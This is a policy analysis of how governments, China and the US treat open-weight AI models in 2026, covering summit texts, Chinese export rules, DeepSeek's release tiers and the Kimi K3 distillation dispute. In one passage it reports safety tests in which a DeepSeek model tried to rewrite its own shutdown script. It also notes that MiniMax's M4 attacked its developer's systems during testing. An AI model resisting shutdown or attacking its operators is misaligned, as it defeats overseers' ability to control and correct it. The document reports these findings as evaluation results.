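The agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only recent text covered here that creates an international body. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all 29 founding members as part of the global South. Among them are Brazil, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa. A Chinese official told Chatham House that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

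*Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He) notes that the announcement of the organisation, the conference chair's statement and President Xi Jinping's speech all stressed openness and wider access, but none explicitly committed China to open-source models. The paper still predicts that the organisation will support an open-source ecosystem built around Chinese technology. Some participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised were more sceptical. They saw few clear commitments and thought that China had built capacity abroad more by releasing models than through diplomacy.

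In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" that favours a pro-growth approach. According to the same participants, many countries in the American-led Pax Silica group want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. A downloaded model would partly solve this problem.

Both companies and states signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call of 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six countries, among them France and Canada. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

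Signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". They promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. Shutdown mechanisms fit closed models best, and it is unclear what Mistral's signature means for its open-weight models.

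Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20, where it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would bring China and the United States back into the discussion.

### How the texts compare

The table lists these texts and the UN ones by date. "General" marks a risk that governments attributed to AI as a whole, and "open" marks one that they mentioned alongside open models.

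| Text | Benefit of openness named | Risk named | Qualifier | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders, September 2023 | None | Bias, privacy, safety (general) | None on openness | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | Cyber, biotechnology, disinformation (general) | None on openness | No |
| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Closing digital divides | "Potential" risks (open) | "Among other methods and business models" | No |
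| OECD AI Principles, revised May 2024 | Better conditions for research | Misuse and safety (general) | Governments "should consider" investing | No |
| Seoul texts, May 2024 | None | Chemical and biological weapons (general) | None on openness | No |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Spreading the gains from AI | "Potential risks" (open) | "Responsible use" | No |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Open models as digital public goods | None specific to openness | Models should be safe, lawful and harmless | No |
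| Paris statement, February 2025 | "Open" AI as an aim | Market concentration (general) | Account taken of international frameworks | No |
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | Capacity, audits, innovation | Fraud, cyberattacks, data manipulation (general) | "In line with national policies and priorities" | No |
| UN resolution 79/325, August 2025 | None, but a topic for discussion | None beside that topic | None on openness | Only on the UN's own work |
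| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Scaling, copying and adapting AI | "Potential security aspects" (general) | "Where appropriate" | No |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | Research, growth, value for money, autonomy | Dual use, vulnerabilities, supply chains (open); cyber, chemical, biological and radiological misuse (general) | Openness "assessed in light of" risks | No |
| APEC Chengdu texts, July 2026 | Innovation in the digital economy | Data breaches, scams, misuse (general) | "Strong security assurance" | No |
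| World AI Cooperation Organization, launch in July 2026 | Wider access, with no explicit promise of open source | Security (general) | None on openness | Only on the organisation's own rules |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | AI "widely available to all" | Risks of frontier models (general) | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |

One might expect texts written by consensus to name the benefits of open models specifically and the risks vaguely, because any government can object to a line. A country whose companies publish weights has a reason to object to a line about the dangers of open weights. Few governments object to praise for wider access, as long as it includes a phrase like "where appropriate".

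The table only partly supports this. Governments have named specific risks, including biological weapons at Seoul and online scams at Chengdu. Some of the benefits they named are vague, since almost any software can be scaled, copied and adapted. The table shows more clearly that governments attribute benefits to open models but most of the specific risks to AI in general. They mentioned risks directly alongside openness in three of the fifteen rows, and only the G7 ministers specified those risks.

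Even the G7 ministers did not mention that users can remove an open model's safeguards or that nobody can recall its weights.

The need for consensus explains some of this. The G7 is a small group without China, and its ministers wrote most plainly about the risks of openness. BRICS is also much smaller than the UN, but it includes China, which publishes most of the strongest open-weight models, and BRICS leaders praised openness without listing its dangers. A group's membership therefore seems to matter more than its size. But China also signed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so its presence alone does not prevent blunt warnings about AI.

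The division of subjects between meetings probably also explains some of the silence. Bletchley and Seoul dealt with dangerous capabilities, while APEC, BRICS and the New Delhi summit dealt largely with growth and access, and open models came up mainly in the second group. The G7 declaration also separates the subjects, placing weapons in its section on security and openness in its section on economic growth. The available drafts do not show which delegations were behind particular changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the silence was negotiated rather than a result of never addressing the two subjects in the same paragraph.

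G7 ministers have asked for work on the risks of open models. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have a large say in whether that work goes ahead.

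## Why does China promote open models, and what limits is it considering?

Chinese officials present open models as a public good that helps poorer countries catch up. Analysts point to domestic reasons, chiefly China's shortage of advanced chips. Beijing has so far let Chinese companies publish even their strongest models. Since the summer of 2026, however, its ministries have discussed limits with the companies and drafted export rules. Scholars and at least one leading developer have also proposed sorting models into tiers before release.

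### What China's own documents promise

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for making AI technology available to the public on open-source terms and for helping developing countries close the gap in AI and in the ability to govern it. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposed cross-border open-source communities and the open flow of non-sensitive technical resources. The exception for sensitive resources already left room for limits. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to help the global South strengthen its AI capabilities, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

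Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 drew more attention than any of these documents, and observers disagreed about what he had committed China to. Quartz (2026) reported that Xi had presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) rejected the idea that Xi had strengthened China's commitment to open weights regardless of the risk.

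The wording of Xi's speech, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), supports Webster. Xi mentions open source once, saying that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He does not mention weights or promise that Chinese companies will publish any particular kind of model. Webster traces the pairing of "open source" and "openness" to a Chinese plan of 2017, before large language models existed, and thinks it still means more than open weights.

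Xi then said that AI must be "secure and controllable", and near the end he called for better measures against loss of control. He made three concrete promises, none of which requires China to publish another model: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six groups of states, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

A less senior official made a clearer pledge. Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, said at the Shanghai meeting that China would provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The pledge does not specify whether these would include the strongest models.

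### The release of Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), making it the largest open model at the time, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Within a day it had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that users see), The Wire China (2026) reported. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the leading American models overall. It published the full weights on 27 July, one day early.

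Officials therefore had eleven days to object. Webster notes that the Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and concludes that officials did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a release. By late July, some people in Washington were discussing banning open-weight models based on their country of origin.

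K3's size may have reassured officials. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. An engineer at Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to use such a model on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the compute, already has stronger models.

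This argument is only partly convincing. An attacker can rent computers by the hour, and a small group may not need to run a model at full capacity to do damage. Hardware also gets cheaper, while the weights stay available.

### Why open models suit a country short of chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang also report that the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts together invested less than $40 billion.

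Publishing weights eases the chip shortage because users can run the model on their own machines. A Chinese company that offers only a closed model must answer every customer's requests with the same scarce chips it needs to train its next model. Zweifel-Keegan describes publishing weights as passing the cost of computing on to the countries that adopt the models. Cheung and Wang add that outside developers improve the models for free. But these developers mostly adapt finished models, so their work does not replace the huge training run the next model will need.

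Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers. Much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, which makes it hard for customers to switch suppliers. When a developer publishes its weights, any Chinese chipmaker can adapt its products to run that model well. Liang told the investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding CUDA's advantage, although factories could not make enough chips and it took four of Huawei's to match one of Nvidia's. Chipmakers' needs explain why developers work closely with them, but not why developers publish their weights, since DeepSeek could give Huawei its weights privately.

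A similar objection applies to use by the Chinese state, because Beijing could presumably make a Chinese company hand over its weights without publishing them. Publication is probably just the easiest way to supply thousands of offices at once. With the weights, government offices, banks and the military can run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified data. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". In a June 2026 article summarised by Cheung and Wang, the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei share the common worries about depending on foreign closed models. They add that a Chinese closed model would keep the data at home and under supervision, but its owner could still cut off the service.

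Chinese companies' wish for users abroad better explains why they publish their models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. Li said Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", the connection through which customers use a model on Zhipu's servers. A customer who does not trust a Chinese company with its data may still download a Chinese model. Webster adds that open releases attract investors and talented staff, create goodwill towards China and may bring business to Chinese cloud companies.

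Liang thinks DeepSeek gives up little by releasing its models, since running a frontier model cheaply takes engineering skill that competitors don't get by downloading it. But much of the case for openness depends on China being behind. Alex He expects Chinese companies to have stronger reasons to protect their weights if they catch up or take the lead.

### Do Chinese rules travel with Chinese models?

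Zhang and Xu are more candid about influence than Chinese officials. They argue that countries that adopt China's open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this "using technology to carry rules". Cheung and Wang report that Zhang considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

The argument is plausible for technical standards. Developers who build on Alibaba's Qwen models, as Singapore's national AI programme has done, get used to Qwen's tools and would have to redo work to switch. Governance norms seem less likely to spread this way. Webster notes that Chinese developers train some political discipline into the weights, so a ministry in another country could adopt Chinese censorship without noticing. But the ministry can fine-tune the model to remove the censorship. DeepSeek publishes most of its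 weights under the MIT licence, which puts almost no conditions on users.

The World AI Cooperation Organization could spread rules more effectively than open models could. In October 2026, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised to make it easier to export technology to the organisation's members for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). A government that wants Chinese technology would then have a practical reason to join the organisation and work on its rules.

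Chinese officials respond indirectly to charges that China is seeking influence, by describing the policy as cooperation. Xi said in Shanghai that China was committed to providing "international public goods", and that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance. Zweifel-Keegan reads this as a reference to the United States. Xi also criticised overstretching the concept of national security and placing one country's security above that of others. These replies do not contradict Zhang and Xu, because a country can gain influence by providing a public good.

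China's offer of open models also addresses part of a real concern, whatever its reasons for publishing them. At the Geneva session on digital divides in July, an official from the UN's disaster-risk office warned countries against depending on technologies they cannot examine, adapt or govern, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026).

### What Chinese scholars propose

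Several Chinese legal scholars want the state to regulate open models according to their risk. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers in May 2026, at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court:

- Developers would file basic and general-purpose technology with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls.
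- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The clause on vulnerabilities is very broad, because almost any model that is good at programming can find some. Officials would have to decide how capable a model must be to go on the list.

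None of this is law. The court hosted Chen's talk but did not rule on the proposal. A state fund supported Huang's research, but that does not make the list government policy. China's "Model Law on Artificial Intelligence" is also a scholars' draft, despite its name. Cheung and Wang still think that tiered regulation is gaining support. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to the public.

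### What the ministries have done

China's Commerce Ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Reuters first reported the talks in July, and *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) summarises its report. The officials also considered treating the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, and limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The restrictions might have applied only to future models, and the officials had not decided whether to introduce them. In the same week, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were warning that regulation could soon change, as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier.

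In Announcement 48 of 16 October (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposed bans include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the technologies that would need a licence include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the state media account Yuyuan Tantian said the rules would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". These are the two most protected categories in Chinese data law.

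The draft would restrict open models less than the July talks had suggested. It would exempt technology that a developer has already published as open source. The spokesperson said that companies wanting to open-source AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so they could go ahead almost as soon as they reported it. Customers abroad could keep using restricted models through apps and other online services, because the technology would stay in China. The export rules would apply if a company installed a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad.

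The scope of the bans is uncertain. If "malicious code generation" means only tools built for that purpose, the ban would leave general-purpose models alone. If it includes any model that can write such code, it could cover the strongest open models, and an automatic licence would not help because nobody may export a banned technology. The spokesperson said that most of the proposed entries had specific technical thresholds, which should settle some of these cases.

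The draft also does little to test whether a model is dangerous. The ministry would learn from an automatic licence what a company is about to publish, but the spokesperson did not describe any safety test that the model would have to pass. This makes the draft less similar to Chen's proposal than its bans and licences suggest.

Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until a revised list takes effect. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them abroad. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was also available for download during the consultation, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

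### Where the companies draw the line

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its own rules for releasing weights. The rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best models already available, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
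|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the relevant safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis of the dangers, strict mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the committee |

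DeepSeek approves weights separately from its online service and tests them without the service's filters. Those filters can make a large difference. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

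The tiers are based on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. This is reasonable, but it makes DeepSeek's caution depend on what its competitors release. If another company published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could move its own, slightly weaker model down to L1. DeepSeek could also publish an L3 model that passed its tests, whereas Chen wants the most sensitive technology to stay closed in principle. DeepSeek also assesses its own models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

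Other companies have kept strong models closed, mostly for business reasons. ByteDance does not publish the weights of its Doubao models. Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max and the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release all weights and managers who wanted revenue from the company's own service. Alibaba now asks outside companies that host Qwen 3.8 for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot does with its models. This condition would probably put both companies' models in the lowest of the G7's four categories of openness.

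In December, MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new M4 model on security grounds and offered them only to approved research institutions in China, as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked the company's own systems. This arrangement resembles the controlled access in Chen's top tier, but it works only if the public version lacks the dangerous abilities. If MiniMax has merely trained the model not to use them, anyone with the weights may be able to restore them by fine-tuning.

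Webster considers fear of dissidents an unlikely reason for Beijing to ban open model releases, because the state already watches online speech closely. A major cyberattack, or proof that a model had helped someone develop a pathogen, would be a more likely reason, especially if the world blamed a Chinese model. Even then, officials could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning releases.

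Officials may also think they have time to restrict releases later. Webster estimates that the best open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so Americans would probably encounter a new danger first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This warning time shrinks as Chinese developers catch up, and it doesn't help with weights they have already published.

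## Why is the United States divided over open-weight models?

The dispute in the United States is over whether companies there should be free to build on Chinese open-weight models. Few American officials want to stop American companies from publishing their own weights. Security officials accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models and want to punish them. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, and much of the technology industry reply that limits on open models would mainly protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors. So far Sacks and his allies have prevented a ban, while security officials have won tighter controls on chips.

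### From monitoring to promotion

In July 2024, a Commerce Department report ordered by President Joe Biden concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the open-weight models then available, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that in the meantime the government gather evidence on what open models can do, compare it with agreed thresholds, and keep the ability to act if a model crossed one. The department judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models and other existing technology.

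In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a "diffusion rule" that treated closed models more strictly than open ones. The rule was mostly about chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, more than any open model had used at the time. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best published one, because restricting those would achieve little if foreigners could download a better model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies were due to comply.

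President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved US policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. The plan said that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the leading ones should be American. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and proposed easier access to compute for start-ups and universities. It already combined this support with suspicion of Chinese models, telling the Commerce Department to check them for Communist Party talking points.

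### The charge of copying

In 2026 the argument turned to how Chinese companies had made their models. OpenAI complained to members of Congress in February that China was "appropriating and repackaging American innovation" through distillation, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities, as Newsday reported. Sacks had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, so the two camps agree that copying happens.

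The US government responded in April. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. On April 23, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). On April 24, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

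Kratsios committed the government to sharing information with American developers and to exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable, but imposed no penalty. The bill would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that officials would have 180 days to identify which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American models, and would publish a list. A committee led by the Commerce Department would then vote on whether to restrict exports to those entities. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. Both chambers still had to approve the bill.

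On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it (Acharya and Chiacu, Reuters, 2026). He did not publish the information. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

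On 21 July, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had answered earlier rumours by telling reporters that K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture and not from distilling existing models. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) lists the three techniques Huang named: a new method of adjusting the weights during training, a more efficient way of handling long texts, and a change in how information passes between the model's layers.

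After Kratsios's post, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company deserved a Guinness record for researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. He dated Fable's release to 1 July and K3's to 15 July (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but it has two gaps. Customers had already been using Fable before the government's order of 12 June, and 1 July was the date Anthropic restored access. A laboratory can also use another model's outputs in the last stage of training, when most of the work is done, so a short interval does not rule out some copying.

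On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless and a double standard, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). At least one, the start-up Thinking Machines, had done something close to this by using an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its own open-weight model, according to Fortune (2026).

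American officials would answer that the method of access matters. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that they treat authorised or small-scale distillation as a normal part of AI development, and large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts, or in breach of a company's terms, as theft. This distinction lets the administration defend open models and still accuse Moonshot. Even if the charge is true, it is not an argument against open weights as such, because Moonshot could have copied Fable and kept K3 closed.

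### What officials considered after Kimi K3

Officials had been discussing limits on Chinese models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that they considered four measures in 2025, but that colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, later left.

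In June 2026, a panel from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exporting controlled American technology requires a licence. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

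K3 revived the discussion among more senior officials. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, debated the options with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The table combines both rounds of discussion.

| Measure | What it would do | When officials considered it |
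|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | Discourage American companies from using Chinese models | 2025 |
| Order on hosting | Let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | Target Chinese open models as a risk to domestic supply chains | 2025 |
| Entity List | Require a licence to supply listed laboratories | 2025 and 2026 |
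| Sanctions | Block dealings with named companies | 2026 |
| Cloud ban | Stop American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models | 2026 |
| Limits on government use | Restrict which models federal agencies may run | 2026 |

None of these measures would remove copies of published weights from people's computers. The Entity List governs what people supply to a company, so it is more likely to burden cloud providers and hosting sites that deal with Moonshot than to stop someone from downloading K3. Sanctions reach further, and Just Security warns that they could affect payments, hosting and licences, and raise hard questions for American firms whose products already use Chinese weights.

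Bessent said publicly that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". But in the same week, British and American government evaluators reported that K3 was significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyberattacks, which made it harder to argue for emergency action. After an industry outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

### The case for restricting Chinese models

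Just Security argues that private defences cannot stop distillation and that only the government can deter it, because the laboratories that distil models gain a lot and risk very little. An American developer can close a fraudulent account, but the account's owner can open another. Developers also hesitate to warn one another about attackers, because they are unsure how much antitrust law lets competitors share.

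A few Chinese laboratories extract abilities from American models and publish the resulting weights. Others build on those weights, and the abilities may reach the Chinese military without the original safeguards. Just Security calls this a "distillation cascade". The worry is serious, but a blacklist handles it poorly because the later users never dealt with the American developer and may not be on any list. The public record does not show how much any particular Chinese laboratory depends on distillation.

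Some analysts would therefore focus on hardware. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, which a laboratory needs even if it has copied much from other models.

Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that distillation could explain K3's performance, but thinks that open-weight models reduce the return on frontier research. K3 cost 15 dollars per million output tokens (short pieces of text) at its launch, while Fable cost 50. If customers switch to nearly equal models at less than a third of the price, the companies that fund the most expensive research have less money for the next round. Ball therefore calls open-weight models a "decelerationist" force. People who want AI development to slow down might see that as an advantage.

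Anthropic wants the government to have standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* contrasts this with Sacks's call for targeted safeguards. Testing before release would be especially valuable for open-weight models, but a US requirement would not bind Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

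### The case against

After K3's launch, Sacks wrote that if the United States slowed itself down with rules, other countries would not follow them. He argued that an American approval process would delay American models while Chinese laboratories kept publishing, so the world would face the same risks with fewer American products. He also accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

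The argument is strong against banning American open-weight models but weaker against testing them. American laboratories usually reach new capabilities first. Hedlin cites a British government estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Testing only American companies' models would still cover the first models to reach a dangerous level of capability, and could give others time to prepare.

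Microsoft and Nvidia led the industry's reply. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter of 24 July, asks policymakers to expand compute for start-ups and researchers, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories argue that a company with its own copy of a model can control its data and avoid paying frontier prices for simple tasks. They accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but want the legal remedies to be narrow.

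The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm would be sensible with a product that the maker can withdraw, but an open-weight model that causes harm stays in circulation, so the new protections would only protect people against later models. The letter does not cover cases where testers find a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it.

Start-ups have a more immediate complaint, because many already depend on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access to such models, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry. A ban would hurt these companies immediately, while their foreign competitors could keep using the models.

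### Who would gain

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models and were both planning to list their shares, cited security when they pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Banning those rivals would also remove the two companies' cheapest competitors.

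The other side has as much at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two other signatories, invest in start-ups that would pay more if closed models were the only choice. On the day of the letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X. He resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

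The companies do not fall into two clear camps. OpenAI signed the letter, as did Google, whose best models are closed, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI says that both open and closed models have a role and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. Its co-founder Greg Brockman denied taking part in any conversation with the administration about a ban. A company can support open weights in general and still want the government to act against one foreign rival. Signing the letter is consistent with both positions because the letter does not mention Chinese models.

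### What Washington has decided

On 2 June, before K3, Trump had ordered agencies to design a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

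The White House completed a framework for this process in August but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies may submit closed models for review before release, and that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. In one respect, closed models need this review least, since they are the ones developers can still correct once released.

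Critics also thought the administration's approach would benefit China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, replied in effect that critics were focusing on the wrong policy, because Chinese laboratories would never have volunteered their models and officials were still negotiating separate limits on the use of those models.

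Those negotiations have not produced a general ban. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou saw a mixture of bans on government purchases, support for American competitors and technical defences by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that could expose the model's reasoning.

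The firmest step was a new rule requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to train their next models but does not affect the weights they have already published.

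The lobbying continues. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Others want Washington to compete harder. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and that closed laboratories sell the right to distil their models. Hedlin adds that if the United States had no frontier open-weight models of its own, China could dismiss any American proposal for joint safety rules as an attempt to hold it back. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect those who meet certain conditions from liability.

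Any future licensing law would also face a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into a licensing system whether or not they do. If the US government agreed to an international rule on releases, it might therefore have to defend that rule in American courts.

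### How the dispute shapes American conduct abroad

The Trump administration objects to UN governance of AI whether or not open models are involved. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only states to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel. The administration is more willing to accept non-binding texts in smaller groups. The day after Kratsios accused Moonshot, APEC's digital ministers adopted their sentence encouraging open-source models, although the United States could have blocked it.

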